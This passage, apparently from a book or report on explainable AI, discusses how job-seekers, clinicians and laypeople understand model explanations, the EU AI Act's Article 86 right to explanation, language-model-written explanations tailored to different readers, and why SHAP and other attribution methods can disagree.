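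Schmude and colleagues suggest that people working alone could concentrate better than groups. Individual participants often read a whole category of sheets in one go, and many calculated Harald's exact score, which none of the groups did. But they also had 20 minutes for the questions instead of 15, and 11 of the 12 had been to university. Education cannot fully explain the difference, since the members of Group G also had degrees and gave up on the calculation.

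The groups were better at arguing about what the explanations meant. In Group G, someone noticed two job-seekers on one of the sheets. Schifteh had a degree and was looking for work in IT, and the system gave her a 30% chance. Martin, a cleaner with only compulsory schooling, got 52%. The group discussed why, and found that Schifteh also lost points for the district she lived in.

In Group B, three people had planned to vote yes. One of them studied the weights, was shocked that the system favoured men and counted care responsibilities only for women, and said there was "a lot of ideology in it". All three changed their votes. Here an explanation gave one person evidence that persuaded others. However, one member did most of the persuading, and Schmude and colleagues wonder what would have happened if that person had argued in favour.

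Group A, the only group to approve the system, shows how discussion can go wrong. Three of its four members had voted no at first. They looked mainly at the sheets about data, and remarked that the system would no longer affect them because they were pensioners. One preferred a flawed system to a counsellor "who doesn't like you", another thought AI was inevitable, and a third agreed for the sake of a joint decision.

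A lively discussion can also stray from the question. Schmude and colleagues use Group C as an example of good collaboration. Its members went through Harald's characteristics to see which he could change, and one suggested that he could marry or have children. But the question was about correcting stored records, so part of their discussion was off topic. The three members gave one, two and one correct answers.

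Across the whole study, 14 of the 43 participants privately voted yes beforehand and 13 did so afterwards. The total barely changed, but working with the explanations and, in the groups, with one another changed many individual votes. Seven people switched to no and six switched to yes.

Self-reported understanding is harder to interpret. Twenty people rated their understanding the same before and after, 12 rated it higher afterwards, and 11 rated it lower, though many said in conversation that they now understood more. Schmude and colleagues think people adjusted their standards once they saw how much there was to know. One participant's rating rose from "very little" to "well", but that person got only half the answers right.

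### Why the job-seekers gave up

The groups of job-seekers most often gave up trying to understand the system. One member thought the answer was probably on a certain sheet but added, "I'm too stupid for that." Another had nothing to say because everything "has already been said". A third compared the sheets to letters from a court: "I understand every single word, but I don't understand the context."

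Four of the eight people in these groups became less confident in their decision, and one became more confident. In the other groups, 13 of 23 gained confidence and one lost it.

These results do not show that job-seekers cannot follow such explanations. Groups A and C did no better on the questions, and the only job-seeker who worked alone, a 28-year-old with a degree, got three out of four. Members of Groups G and H already knew and trusted one another, whereas the job-seekers may have been afraid of looking foolish in front of people they did not know. The sheets were also full of text, and the exact weights were two levels below the basic explanation.

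Schmude and colleagues recommend designing explanations together with affected people, offering versions in simple language, and starting groups with an easy shared task. They also suggest asking one group member to argue the opposite case, which might have helped Group A. These ideas are reasonable, but the study did not test them.

The job-seekers were also more favourable to the system than the professionals. In the final private vote, four of the eight said yes, compared with two of the 16 people in the groups that Schmude and colleagues class as domain experts. These numbers are small, and some of the job-seekers had given up on the explanations. Some may also have preferred a score to an unfriendly counsellor, as the pensioner in Group A did. Still, a team that had asked only counsellors would not have heard this view. A joint vote can also hide support for a system. Group F decided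 against it, although three of its five members privately voted yes both before and after.

The study cannot show whether explanations help people of different backgrounds work together, because it compares individuals with groups whose members all had the same role, and no data scientist took part. Job-seekers, for example, could not ask a developer why care counted only for women.

### Explanations that pass through someone else

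Many affected people would get their explanation from an intermediary. In the Austrian plan, this would probably have been the counsellor, and in a hospital it is usually the doctor.

In *It's Not Just for Trust*, Morrison and colleagues developed explanations for a clinical decision-support system over repeated sessions with clinical stakeholders. They then used a detailed prototype to explore what else such explanations could do, and identified four uses: exploring treatment options together, identifying and reflecting on treatment plans, communicating with other people involved, and health education. In each of these, a clinician could use the explanation to talk with a patient as well as to check the model.

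People saw these uses in a prototype, but that does not show that patients make better decisions with it. Exploring treatment options also requires more from a model than predicting risk. Suppose the doctor and the elderly patient with asthma use the pneumonia model to discuss going home. The model's 14% is not the patient's risk at home, however clearly the doctor explains it. A chart can help two people discuss a treatment and still mislead them both if the model was not designed to compare treatments.

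Sometimes the affected person passes the explanation on to others. In *EUCA*, a framework for designing explanations with people who have no technical knowledge, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) worked with 32 laypeople on decisions about health, safety, finance and education. Some wanted a report they could show to family or doctors. Such a report has to make sense to someone who has never seen the system and cannot ask its makers about it. A language model could draft the report, but somebody would still have to check it against the model being explained.

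Jin and colleagues gave participants cards showing twelve forms of explanation and had them choose, sort and combine the cards into a rough design. They included only forms that existing algorithms could produce, because designers who start from users' wishes may promise something that nobody can build. The cards covered:

- features: how much an input counts, how its effect changes with its value, and how inputs interact
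- examples: similar, typical and counterfactual cases
- rules: single rules and decision trees
- background: the input, the output, the dataset and the model's performance

This gives people real choices about the design and spares developers from guessing what laypeople would like. But none of the twelve forms covers who decided to use the system, why its use is justified or how to object. No algorithm can produce this information from a model, so a team that offers affected people only what its explanation software can generate will leave out much of what the participants in *Information That Matters* asked about.

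### From an explanation to an objection

*A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) quotes participants in the United States who saw explanations as the basis for challenging a decision. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," one said. Another pointed out that an explanation might show that you have no reason to appeal. Participants also thought explanations could reveal wrong data or discrimination, and help people do better next time, for instance by improving their credit score. Some saw an explanation as a sign of respect.

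What the explanation should contain depends on the objection. Harald could object in several ways:

| Objection | What Harald would need to know |
|---|---|
| A record about him is wrong | What the agency has stored, and how to correct it |
| The system ignores something important | Which inputs it uses |
| An input counts unfairly | How much it counts, and how the score would differ for someone else |
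| The score should not decide what help he gets | What the score is for, and what his counsellor is free to do |

The system counts Harald's work history against him, but no input records that he spent part of that time looking after his mother. He has a good case for objecting to this omission. A feature attribution would show him only the effect of his work history. To notice the omission, he needs the full list of inputs, including those that made no difference to his score.

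Counterfactual explanations can also be more useful for objecting to a decision than for giving advice. Suppose the system puts a woman in the low group, and changing only her gender in the records would move her to the middle group. She can't act on this as advice, but it is strong evidence that the system treats her differently because she is a woman. A designer who shows people only the changes they could make, such as taking a course, would filter out this explanation.

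A person who wants to object also depends on the explanation being faithful, often more than a developer does. A developer can rerun the model, but Harald would have to rely on the agency's own account of the decision he disputes, and the agency has an interest in making that decision look reasonable. The Austrian model is a logistic regression, so an outsider with the weights and Harald's records could recalculate his score. If the model were a neural network, the agency could give him a SHAP chart that he has no way to check.

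Finally, Harald needs a way to raise his objection. In the exercise, he can correct his data but cannot appeal for the training he wants.

### What EU law gives an affected person

Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a right to an explanation of individual decisions. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places it in the Act's section on remedies. According to the text in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the right depends on three conditions:

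1. An organisation has made a decision on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act.
2. The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them to a similar degree.
3. The person considers that this harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The organisation must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

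The Annex III list covers areas such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains. Article 86 excludes listed systems for critical infrastructure. It also allows exceptions in EU or national law and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, according to the copy of the article published by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX. Many medical systems count as high-risk because they are part of a regulated medical device, which comes under a different annex. A patient may therefore have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of a model's part in their treatment.

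The wording covers some of what affected people want to know. Harald should be able to learn from an account of the system's part in the procedure whether his counsellor made a judgement or simply accepted the score. But the article does not mention the purpose of the system or the reasons for choosing its inputs, and does not specify whether "main elements" include the weights. It also does not give anyone a right to have the decision changed.

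The Act's introductory recitals, which help people interpret it, go further. Under Recital 171, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights (DATUREX, *Recital 171*). A list of inputs that left Harald unable to tell whether he had grounds for a complaint would arguably fall short. However, the recital refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, a word the article does not use. An agency could argue that its counsellors made the decisions and only consulted the score.

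It is less clear when people can start using the right. Sozialministerium (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change the article or this general date of application. But it postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the requirements for them, until 2 December 2027. The Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before then only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

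If a bank refuses someone a loan in December 2026, that person can therefore argue that Article 86 is already in force. The bank could reply that the classification rules do not apply yet, or that its system predates them. The dates alone do not settle the dispute, so a court may have to decide.

Companies may also comply with the Act without helping anybody. For *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) interviewed eight specialists in law, compliance and AI about the Act's transparency requirements. Several complained that the Act does not define a good enough explanation, and one expected "superficial explanations just to meet regulations". Only eight of the 50 people contacted took part, and the interviews dealt mainly with duties to a system's professional users rather than with Article 86. Still, Article 86's wording, "clear and meaningful", leaves at least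 as much room for superficial compliance, such as a standard letter that names a few inputs without explaining the decision.

### Having a say before the decision

Article 86 applies once an organisation has made a decision about someone. By then the developers have chosen the inputs, and an objection may correct one person's result without changing the system. To change the system itself, affected people need explanations during development and someone who will act on their response.

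There is much less evidence of affected people changing models than of domain experts doing so. At Google, pathologists' reactions led engineers to adjust a cancer model to miss fewer tumours. The participants in *EUCA* influenced designs for explanations, not the models behind them. The person with diabetes who extended the dog analogy came up with a requirement for future software. The Austrian system had already been on hold for some time when participants in Schmude and colleagues' study voted on it.

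Schmude and colleagues point to earlier projects in which small panels of citizens helped to design algorithmic policies. They suggest that explanations could support such discussions in settings such as consultation workshops modelled on legal clinics, union meetings about AI at work, and community "contestation cafés". Groups could also attach conditions to their approval, as the study's participants could, which would give developers more information than a yes or no.

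The objection in Group B could easily have become such a condition. Counting care responsibilities for men as well as women means changing an input and retraining the model, which a data scientist could try within days if the agency had the records. The agency would also have to decide whether time spent on care should lower anyone's score at all, and Harald would have a better claim than the data scientist to be heard on that.

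## One explanation for everyone or a version for each audience

One of the job-seekers who struggled with the Austrian explanation sheets understood every word but not the context. A simpler version might have helped. But if Harald reads a simple text, his counsellor reads a professional one and the developer reads a table of weights, they may argue about his score without realising they have read different things. A single explanation avoids this problem but may suit none of them. In terms of the earlier claims about sharing, the choice is between giving every group the same artefact and presenting the same evidence in several ways.

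### The same slides, read differently

Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024), in *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, showed 39 people the same slides about a model that classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Some were mycologists or experienced mushroom enthusiasts, some were students with experience of analysing data, and the rest were students of the social sciences and humanities. The slides contained SHAP and LIME charts, counterfactual explanations, simple rules and graphs of the data. Participants thought aloud as they went through the slides.

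The experts judged the slides by what they knew about mushrooms. When the researchers asked how a chart helped tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, every expert replied that this depends on the species. Some stopped interpreting the charts and talked about mushroom biology instead. According to Bobek and colleagues, some of these experts could not read the chart and so talked about what they did know, while others saw no value in a chart that doesn't help identify the species.

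Most students tried to decode the charts and rarely considered the data or real mushrooms. Some who said they knew a lot about mushrooms were even willing to trust the AI over their own knowledge. Some assumed that experts had helped compile the data, while others suspected that ChatGPT had invented it. The suspicious students were wrong about ChatGPT but right that some of the data was artificial, because the dataset includes hypothetical mushrooms generated from a smaller number of real ones.

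Much of this would not have shown up in a questionnaire alone. The experts and the students with technical training rated the explanations as fairly understandable, although the experts felt overwhelmed more often than the students. Only the students without technical training found the explanations rather incomprehensible.

The students may have been more deferential because teachers conducted the interviews, but this doesn't explain why the experts kept bringing up species. A team could use both groups' readings, since the experts found gaps in the data, and the students pointed out missing legends and titles and asked for explanations of how each chart works.

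Training in AI doesn't guarantee a careful reading either. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) summarises *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan and colleagues, 2024), a study that compared people with and without an AI background. Both groups placed unwarranted faith in numerical explanations, and both found explanations useful in ways the designers had not intended. If the data scientist gets the numbers and everyone else gets plain words, the data scientist may therefore still trust the numbers too much.

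### One text for several groups of colleagues

BMW's experience suggests that one explanation can sometimes suit several groups. Car dealers ask the company to help pay for repairs that the warranty no longer covers. A model recommends what share BMW should pay, and an assessor decides. *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* (Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of assessors, IT specialists and business staff (including managers and internal auditors) about how to explain the recommendations.

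In the first survey, 36 people rated four types of explanation, including rules and counterfactuals. They found all four useful and had no strong preference. Haas and colleagues suspect that many participants did not fully understand the differences between the types, because the survey described the explanations only in words.

In the second survey, 23 people saw realistic examples of four designs. The favourite was a text that ranked the inputs without giving their exact weights. This surprised Haas and colleagues. They had expected people to like rules, because the company already used a rule-based system, and managers to want an overview of the whole model, but all the groups tended to prefer looking at specific cases. Being able to examine the recommendations also led people to discuss whether the model was fair and whether their own decisions were biased.

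The agreement is weaker than it first appears. Only about half of the participants chose the text. The preference was statistically significant in the whole sample and among the 11 assessors, but Haas and colleagues report no significant preference among the six IT specialists or the six business staff. They also conclude that the groups agree the text is easy to understand, partly because a test found no difference between them, but with groups this small, the test could easily have missed a difference.

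These groups also had more in common than mycologists and students do. They dealt with the same kind of request, for the same company, in a single national market. A shared text is a sensible first step for colleagues like these. Nobody asked the car owners, so there is no reason to assume the same text would satisfy a customer whose request BMW had refused.

### How language models write for different readers

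Until recently, a team that wanted several versions had to write them by hand. Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, describe XstrAI, a system that turns the SHAP values for one prediction into separate texts for a patient, a doctor and a data scientist. It works in five steps:

1. A program puts the prediction, the patient's data, the SHAP values and some rules about permissible claims into a fixed file called an explanation card. Every version starts from the same card.
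2. A language model plans the text for one type of reader, choosing the order, tone, level of detail and necessary cautions.
3. The same model, in a second role, writes the text from the card and the plan.
4. A language model from another developer reviews the text.
5. If the reviewer rejects the text, the system revises the plan, the wording or both. It does this at most twice.

The reviewer checks that the facts come from the card and that the text preserves the direction and relative size of each input's effect. The text must describe the model's behaviour without presenting it as a diagnosis or a cause, and must not give advice about treatment, prognosis or lifestyle. The language must also suit the reader.

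In one case about stroke risk, the first draft of the explanation for the patient listed all the main inputs as reasons for the positive prediction, but two of them, hypertension and gender, had lowered the score. The reviewer caught this and asked the writer to separate the inputs that raised the score from those that lowered it.

Musicco and colleagues tested XstrAI on 208 predictions of diabetes or stroke. Three other language models matched every text to its intended reader. They also ranked the texts against those from 11 alternative set-ups, most of them simpler versions of the same system. XstrAI ranked first for doctors and patients but third for data scientists, behind two set-ups that used a single prompt naming the audience. The three models' rankings agreed well for patients and data scientists but poorly for doctors, so XstrAI's first place for doctors is weaker evidence.

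Five doctors, five data scientists and five laypeople standing in for patients then rated only the texts written for their own group. On a five-point scale, the doctors gave an average of 4.1 for trust and 4.3 for usefulness, while the laypeople gave 3.0 and 3.5. Nobody had to discuss a case with someone who had read a different version, so the ratings don't show whether separate versions help people work together.

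More worryingly, the texts for patients were less accurate than those for doctors and data scientists. Musicco and colleagues had a language model extract the direction of each input's effect from the texts and compared it with the card. The texts for doctors and data scientists scored a perfect 1.00, but those for patients scored 0.70. Patient texts from the single prompts scored 0.99, so the more elaborate system did worse here despite having a reviewer.

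Some of the difference may come from omissions rather than errors, because the scoring evidently penalises missing information. The patient texts scored zero for reporting the patient's measurements, which XstrAI leaves out on purpose. Omissions can still matter, though, because a patient who doesn't learn whether an input raised or lowered the risk can't question its effect.

The patient versions also changed the order of the inputs. Inputs a person can change, such as body mass index, moved up by an average of 0.6 places, while inputs they can't change, such as age, moved down by an average of 0.3. Musicco and colleagues intended this, and it makes sense if the aim is to help people improve their health. The new order is less suitable for checking a decision, because an input that nobody can change may still be recorded incorrectly.

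### What readers gain

*ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) describes a simpler approach in which software sends SHAP values and charts to one of OpenAI's language models. A developer can add the purpose of the model being explained, the reader's language, whether the reader is an expert, and plain names for the inputs. In early trials, the language model sometimes confused the average prediction for everyone with the prediction for one person, so the software now includes definitions of both.

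Five laypeople and two doctors rated how well they understood explanations of a model for liver disease. These are their average scores out of five:

| Explanation | Laypeople | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart alone | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Chart with a generic text | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Chart with a text adapted to the context | 3.3 | 4.2 |

The adapted text roughly halved the gap between the groups, but the laypeople still only reached the level where the doctors had started. Some laypeople particularly valued having the text in their own language, while the doctors cared more about brevity. The study had seven participants, so these figures are only a first indication.

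One of the published texts also shows how a helpful addition can go wrong. It says that a high level of the enzyme GGT raised the patient's predicted risk, and adds that the problem is "possibly due to alcohol use". Nothing in the SHAP values supports this. The language model applied a general medical association to a particular patient. A doctor would probably recognise alcohol as one possible cause among several, but a patient could read the remark as an accusation, and a relative who saw it might believe it.

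Truss and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, in which 128 people looked at seven charts with and without a text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The charts covered subjects such as credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. The researchers had asked the model for a single text per chart that would suit non-technical users, engineers and decision-makers.

With the texts, people's average rating of their own understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of five, and their trust in the predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Those who rarely used explanation tools gained the most. The results were similar for the 75 people who passed all the attention and honesty checks.

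These ratings don't show that anyone understood the charts better, because there was no comprehension test. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text can create an illusion of understanding. The texts also went beyond interpreting the charts, since the prompt called for a conclusion about how the system helps people and any evidence that it improves accuracy. In the text about circuit boards, for example, readers learned that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That could make anyone trust the system more, whether or not they could read the heatmap.

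### Asking questions instead of reading a text

A conversation can adapt to a person without anyone deciding in advance what that person needs. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compared a conversational assistant with a dashboard of charts, both of which explained the same heart disease model with the same methods. Ten people with healthcare backgrounds took part, but the researchers excluded five whose answers suggested they had used AI improperly or otherwise taken part dishonestly for the payment.

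The difference was clearest when the remaining five had to name the input that contributed most to one patient's prediction. Four got it right with the assistant. With the dashboard, all five named the input that mattered most across all patients. The dashboard shows both rankings in adjacent panels, and two participants said they could not tell which to use.

The assistant caused a different confusion. When asked to describe the model behind the predictions, one participant said it was Gemini, the language model that ran the conversation, but the predictions came from a small decision tree. Someone who makes this mistake may judge the prediction by how well the chatbot writes.

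Participants generally found the assistant clearer and easier to use, but did not trust it more. The participant with the most clinical experience rated the two tools equally. All three people Barbu and colleagues interviewed wanted the two combined. Five participants are too few to establish which tool is better, but the mistakes are specific enough to help designers.

Everyone who opens the dashboard can see the same panels, which is an advantage for a group, though this study did not test it. With an assistant, a doctor who asks about asthma and a patient who asks about going home will get different answers, and neither will know what the other has learned unless they compare conversations.

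### Testing three versions for consistency

Versions can differ in wording without contradicting one another, and in the pneumonia example a person can check for contradictions by hand. Suppose a language model has drafted three explanations of the elderly patient's prediction.

For the data scientist:

> The baseline score is −2.0. Age adds 0.8 and asthma subtracts 0.6, giving a total of −1.8. This corresponds to a predicted risk of 14%, which is below the 20% threshold. The records reflect the care patients received, so the predicted risk may be too low for someone who goes home. The doctors suspect that intensive care explains the negative asthma score, but nobody has checked.

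For the doctor:

> The predicted risk of death is 14%, so the model recommends treatment at home. Asthma lowers the predicted risk by about three-quarters as much as age raises it. Past patients with asthma survived more often because they went straight to intensive care, so the 14% figure may be too low for a patient with asthma who is treated at home.

For the patient:

> The program puts your risk of dying at about 14 in 100, which is below the level for a hospital bed. Your age raised the figure, and your asthma lowered it by slightly less. This does not mean that asthma protects you. People with asthma may have done well because they had more intensive care, so your risk at home may be higher than this. Please tell us if you do not have asthma.

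The test compares what the three drafts claim about the same four things:

| | Data scientist | Doctor | Patient | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direction** | Age up, asthma down | Age up, asthma down | Age up, asthma down | Yes |
| **Relative size** | 0.8 against 0.6 | Asthma about three-quarters of age | Asthma a little less than age | Yes |
| **Uncertainty** | May be too low at home | May be too low at home | May be too low at home | Yes |
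| **Causal claim** | Intensive care is an unchecked suspicion | Intensive care is the cause | Intensive care is a possible cause | No |

The doctor's draft presents a suspicion as fact. This could do harm, because a doctor who believes the matter is settled has no reason to help check it. Changing "because they went straight to intensive care" to "probably because they went straight to intensive care, though nobody has checked" would fix the problem.

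The relative size of effects is harder to compare if the drafts use percentages, because the figures depend on the order in which the factors are mentioned. If a draft mentions age first, asthma lowers the risk by nine percentage points, from 23% to 14%. If it mentions asthma first, the drop is five points, from 12% to 7%. A doctor who has read "nine points" and a patient who has read "five points" would seem to disagree, although both figures are correct. The log-odds scores don't depend on the order, so a team should either compare those or use the same order in every version.

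### The fact that only the patient can correct

A language model could easily leave asthma out of the patient's version. The patient can't change it, so a system that favours changeable inputs would move it down the list. A cautious editor might also remove it, since a patient who reads that asthma lowered the risk may feel falsely reassured. The result might be:

> The program estimates your risk of dying at about 14 in 100, which is below the level for hospital admission. Your age raised the figure.

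Every sentence agrees with the data scientist's table, so a reviewer that checks only what is in the text would accept it. But suppose the patient doesn't have asthma, and somebody recorded it by mistake years ago when a doctor prescribed an inhaler for a bad cough. Without the asthma entry, the model would have recommended a hospital bed.

The data scientist and the doctor can both see the asthma score, but neither has reason to doubt the diagnosis behind it. The patient knows the diagnosis is wrong but doesn't know it affected the recommendation. The only other personal detail in the calculation is age, which the hospital is much less likely to have got wrong, so leaving asthma out of the patient's explanation removes the one fact the patient could have corrected.

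To catch this, the test needs a fifth check that every version mentions any input that changed the decision, as asthma did here. A version can leave out an input that made little difference, as long as the reader can find it elsewhere.

This rule works well with two inputs but less well with the 56 terms of the real model. For a patient just below the threshold, many small terms could each have changed the decision, and a text listing them all would no longer be simple. Two wrong entries might also change the decision together when neither would alone. A short text can't cover all these cases, so the patient, like Harald, also needs access to the full list.

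### One source beneath all the versions

XstrAI already produces every version from the same explanation card. Musicco and colleagues also keep the plans, drafts and reviews, so a developer can trace a mistake. But the reviewer compares each text only with the card, not with the versions for other readers, and the patient receives only the finished text. For the card to be useful in a dispute, the patient and the doctor would have to be able to open it together.

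The assistant that Barbu and colleagues tested protects the source more strictly. The language model uses the user's question to choose a calculation, such as computing the SHAP values for patient 42. A separate program runs the calculation and displays the result in a fixed format. The language model never receives the result, so it can't misquote it or add a false cause. This separation also keeps patients' records away from the company that provides the language model.

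This approach gives up some flexibility. One participant complained that the assistant tended to return a ranked table when asked for the single most important factor. The language model can also still choose the wrong calculation. In a test with 343 requests, the model used in the study chose correctly 87% of the time overall, but in only two of the 15 cases where the request conflicted with the earlier conversation. When the user had not specified a patient, some of the other models tested chose patient 0 or 1 without telling the user. The user would then see accurate figures about the wrong person, so the display should always identify the patient.

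Others doubt that explanations should stay so close to the model. In *Leveraging Generative AI for Human Understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025) propose "Explanatory AI", which would help people see why a recommendation makes sense in their work. A nurse who has to act on a recommendation, for example, needs more than a list of SHAP values. Where appropriate, Explanatory AI would favour explanations that are plausible in context over ones that correspond strictly to the algorithm. The researchers developed the idea from existing research and from interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts, and intend it to complement conventional explanations.

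The asthma score shows the danger of this approach. If asked why it makes sense to send the patient home, a language model might write that the asthma is well controlled and that the patient knows how to watch for breathing problems. A doctor would find this reasonable and would no longer see the minus sign, which is the best clue that something is wrong. A good explanation should make it easy to notice that the recommendation doesn't make sense.

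Meske and colleagues are right that people need context, but a team can keep it separate from the account of the model. The shared source could have one column for what the model calculated and another for what people know about it. The asthma row would contain the score of −0.6, the date and origin of the diagnosis, and the doctor's comment about intensive care, marked as unchecked. Each reader's text could use both columns, as long as it kept them separate and linked each statement to its row. A patient who disputed the diagnosis could then point to the same row the doctor and the data scientist were using.

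## Agreeing on a false account, and how to measure shared understanding

A shared source lets the patient, the doctor and the data scientist point to the same row, but this only helps if the row is correct. If the pneumonia model were a neural network and a chart wrongly showed asthma raising the elderly patient's score, all three could agree that the risk was only 14% even after allowing for the asthma. The asthma would actually have lowered the score, making the model more likely to favour sending the patient home.

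In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) list several ways an explanation can go wrong, with examples from credit scoring. An unfaithful explanation might cite stable employment when the model doesn't use it. An unstable one changes when somebody runs the same method again on the same model and data. A rejected applicant who gets a cherry-picked explanation might hear that she should earn more and borrow less, but not that the bank would have approved the same application from a man.

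Martens and colleagues define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model. This definition is hard to reconcile with their own warning that a doctor may follow bad advice simply because the explanation doesn't conflict with what the doctor already believes. In a group, each person may also treat the others' agreement as confirmation, even though they are all relying on the same chart.

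### When methods contradict each other

One way to catch a false explanation is to produce another with a different method, but the two often conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies in the United States. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One interviewee described a rejected loan application in which a bankruptcy contributed to the rejection according to one explanation and weighed against rejection according to another.

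The interviewees rarely compared the sizes of the scores, because different methods measure different things. They cared about which inputs came top, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures of agreement. For example, suppose two charts for the same patient have these top three inputs:

| Rank | One chart | Another chart |
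|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age (raises risk) | Asthma (lowers risk) |
| 2 | Asthma (lowers risk) | Age (raises risk) |
| 3 | Heart rate (raises risk) | Blood pressure (raises risk) |

The charts share two of their three inputs, so their feature agreement is 2/3. Each shared input has the same direction in both charts, so sign agreement is also 2/3. Neither has the same position in both, so rank agreement is zero. If the doctor saw one chart and the data scientist the other, they would agree on whether asthma raised or lowered the prediction but not on which input mattered most.

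Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on models trained with data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On the news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed well when both scored whole regions (a rank correlation of 0.90), but the scores from two methods that rated individual pixels had almost no correlation (0.001).

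In a separate survey, 25 academics and practitioners saw pairs of charts for the same prediction and said which they would rely on. Some preferred a method for its theory or its newness (33%), or because they considered it suitable for data in tables (23%). Others chose the chart that better matched their intuition (32%). Choosing by intuition would have failed with the asthma score, because only the false chart makes medical sense.

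Fourteen of these people had met such contradictions in their own work. Seven resolved them with a personal rule of thumb, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. The paper prominently reports that 86% used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, which is 12 of these 14 people.

Krishna and colleagues also cite *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), in which Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists did not understand these tools well and could not use them effectively to debug models. The tools and their users may have improved since then. But when a doctor leaves the data scientist to choose between two charts, the choice may still depend on a rule of thumb.

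### How two correct charts can disagree

Charts can contradict each other even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose the pneumonia model also has an input for whether a patient uses an inhaler, but always gives it a score of zero. In the hospital's records, everyone with asthma has an inhaler and nobody else does. The elderly patient has both. The asthma score is still −0.6 for this patient, and it averages zero over all patients.

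Because SHAP averages the effect of adding an input over the possible orders, it needs a score for a patient when it has only one of the two inputs. Marginal SHAP fills in the missing input from patients picked at random. Conditional SHAP fills it in only from patients who match on the input it already has. These are the average scores from asthma and the inhaler together:

| Inputs included | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
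|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Asthma only | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Inhaler only | 0 | −0.6 |
| Both | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The methods differ only when they include the inhaler alone. Marginal SHAP then takes the asthma entry from any patient in the hospital, so the average is zero. Conditional SHAP takes it from patients with inhalers, who all have asthma, so the average is −0.6.

In marginal SHAP, asthma lowers the score by 0.6 whether it comes before or after the inhaler, and the inhaler never changes anything. In conditional SHAP, whichever input comes first gets the whole −0.6 and the other gets nothing. Averaging the two orders gives these charts:

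| Input | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Inhaler | 0 | −0.3 |
| Total | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Both charts are correct, but the marginal chart shows how the model calculates the score, while the conditional chart shows what you can infer about the score from each input. Someone who knew only that a patient had an inhaler would be right to expect a lower score.

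The team would be wrong to read the conditional chart as a description of the model's calculation. The doctor, the data scientist and the patient might agree that the inhaler lowered the score, then delete it from the record and find that the prediction does not change.

Marginal SHAP has a different weakness. It tests the model on patients who have an inhaler but no asthma, and the records contain no such patients. This does no harm here, because inhalers don't affect the model's output. But a neural network can produce strange outputs for combinations that were absent from its training data, and the chart would then partly reflect those outputs. Conditional SHAP avoids impossible patients, but it requires estimating how the inputs depend on one another. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two approaches are only sure to agree if the inputs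 are independent, which is rare in medical records.

Sarpong and Commey trace many other contradictions to similar choices, such as the reference point. An age of 80 counts for more when compared with a 40-year-old than with the average pneumonia patient. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and propose a checklist for reporting them. Reporting only the method's name isn't enough, because its settings can change the result, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out in work on detecting floods in radar images. Two colleagues who both used SHAP may therefore have explanations that answer different questions.

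### Contradictions as clues

Recent work tries to explain these contradictions instead of just counting them. *GRANITE* (2026) addresses two causes, correlated inputs and interactions between inputs. Suppose a model adds 0.4 to the score only if a patient has both cancer and chronic lung disease. For a patient with both, PredDiff would credit 0.4 to each disease because it counts the full interaction for each input. SHAP would credit 0.2 to each if the comparison were with a patient who had neither.

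*GRANITE* divides the data into regions where these causes have less influence, so that the methods agree more. In the inhaler example, the hospital could explain patients with asthma separately. Both versions of SHAP would then give asthma and the inhaler a score of zero, because this patient doesn't differ from the rest of the group in either. The charts would agree, but they would no longer show the minus sign, and the doctor would have to find it by comparing patients with and without asthma.

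Contradictions can also come from the choice of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) points to the type of model as a main cause of different attributions among models that make the same predictions. In the inhaler example, a second model could give −0.3 for asthma and −0.3 for the inhaler. It would make the same predictions as the original for every patient in the records, so no accuracy test on those records could tell the two apart. But if someone without asthma had an inhaler for a bad cough, the second model would lower their score and the original wouldn't.

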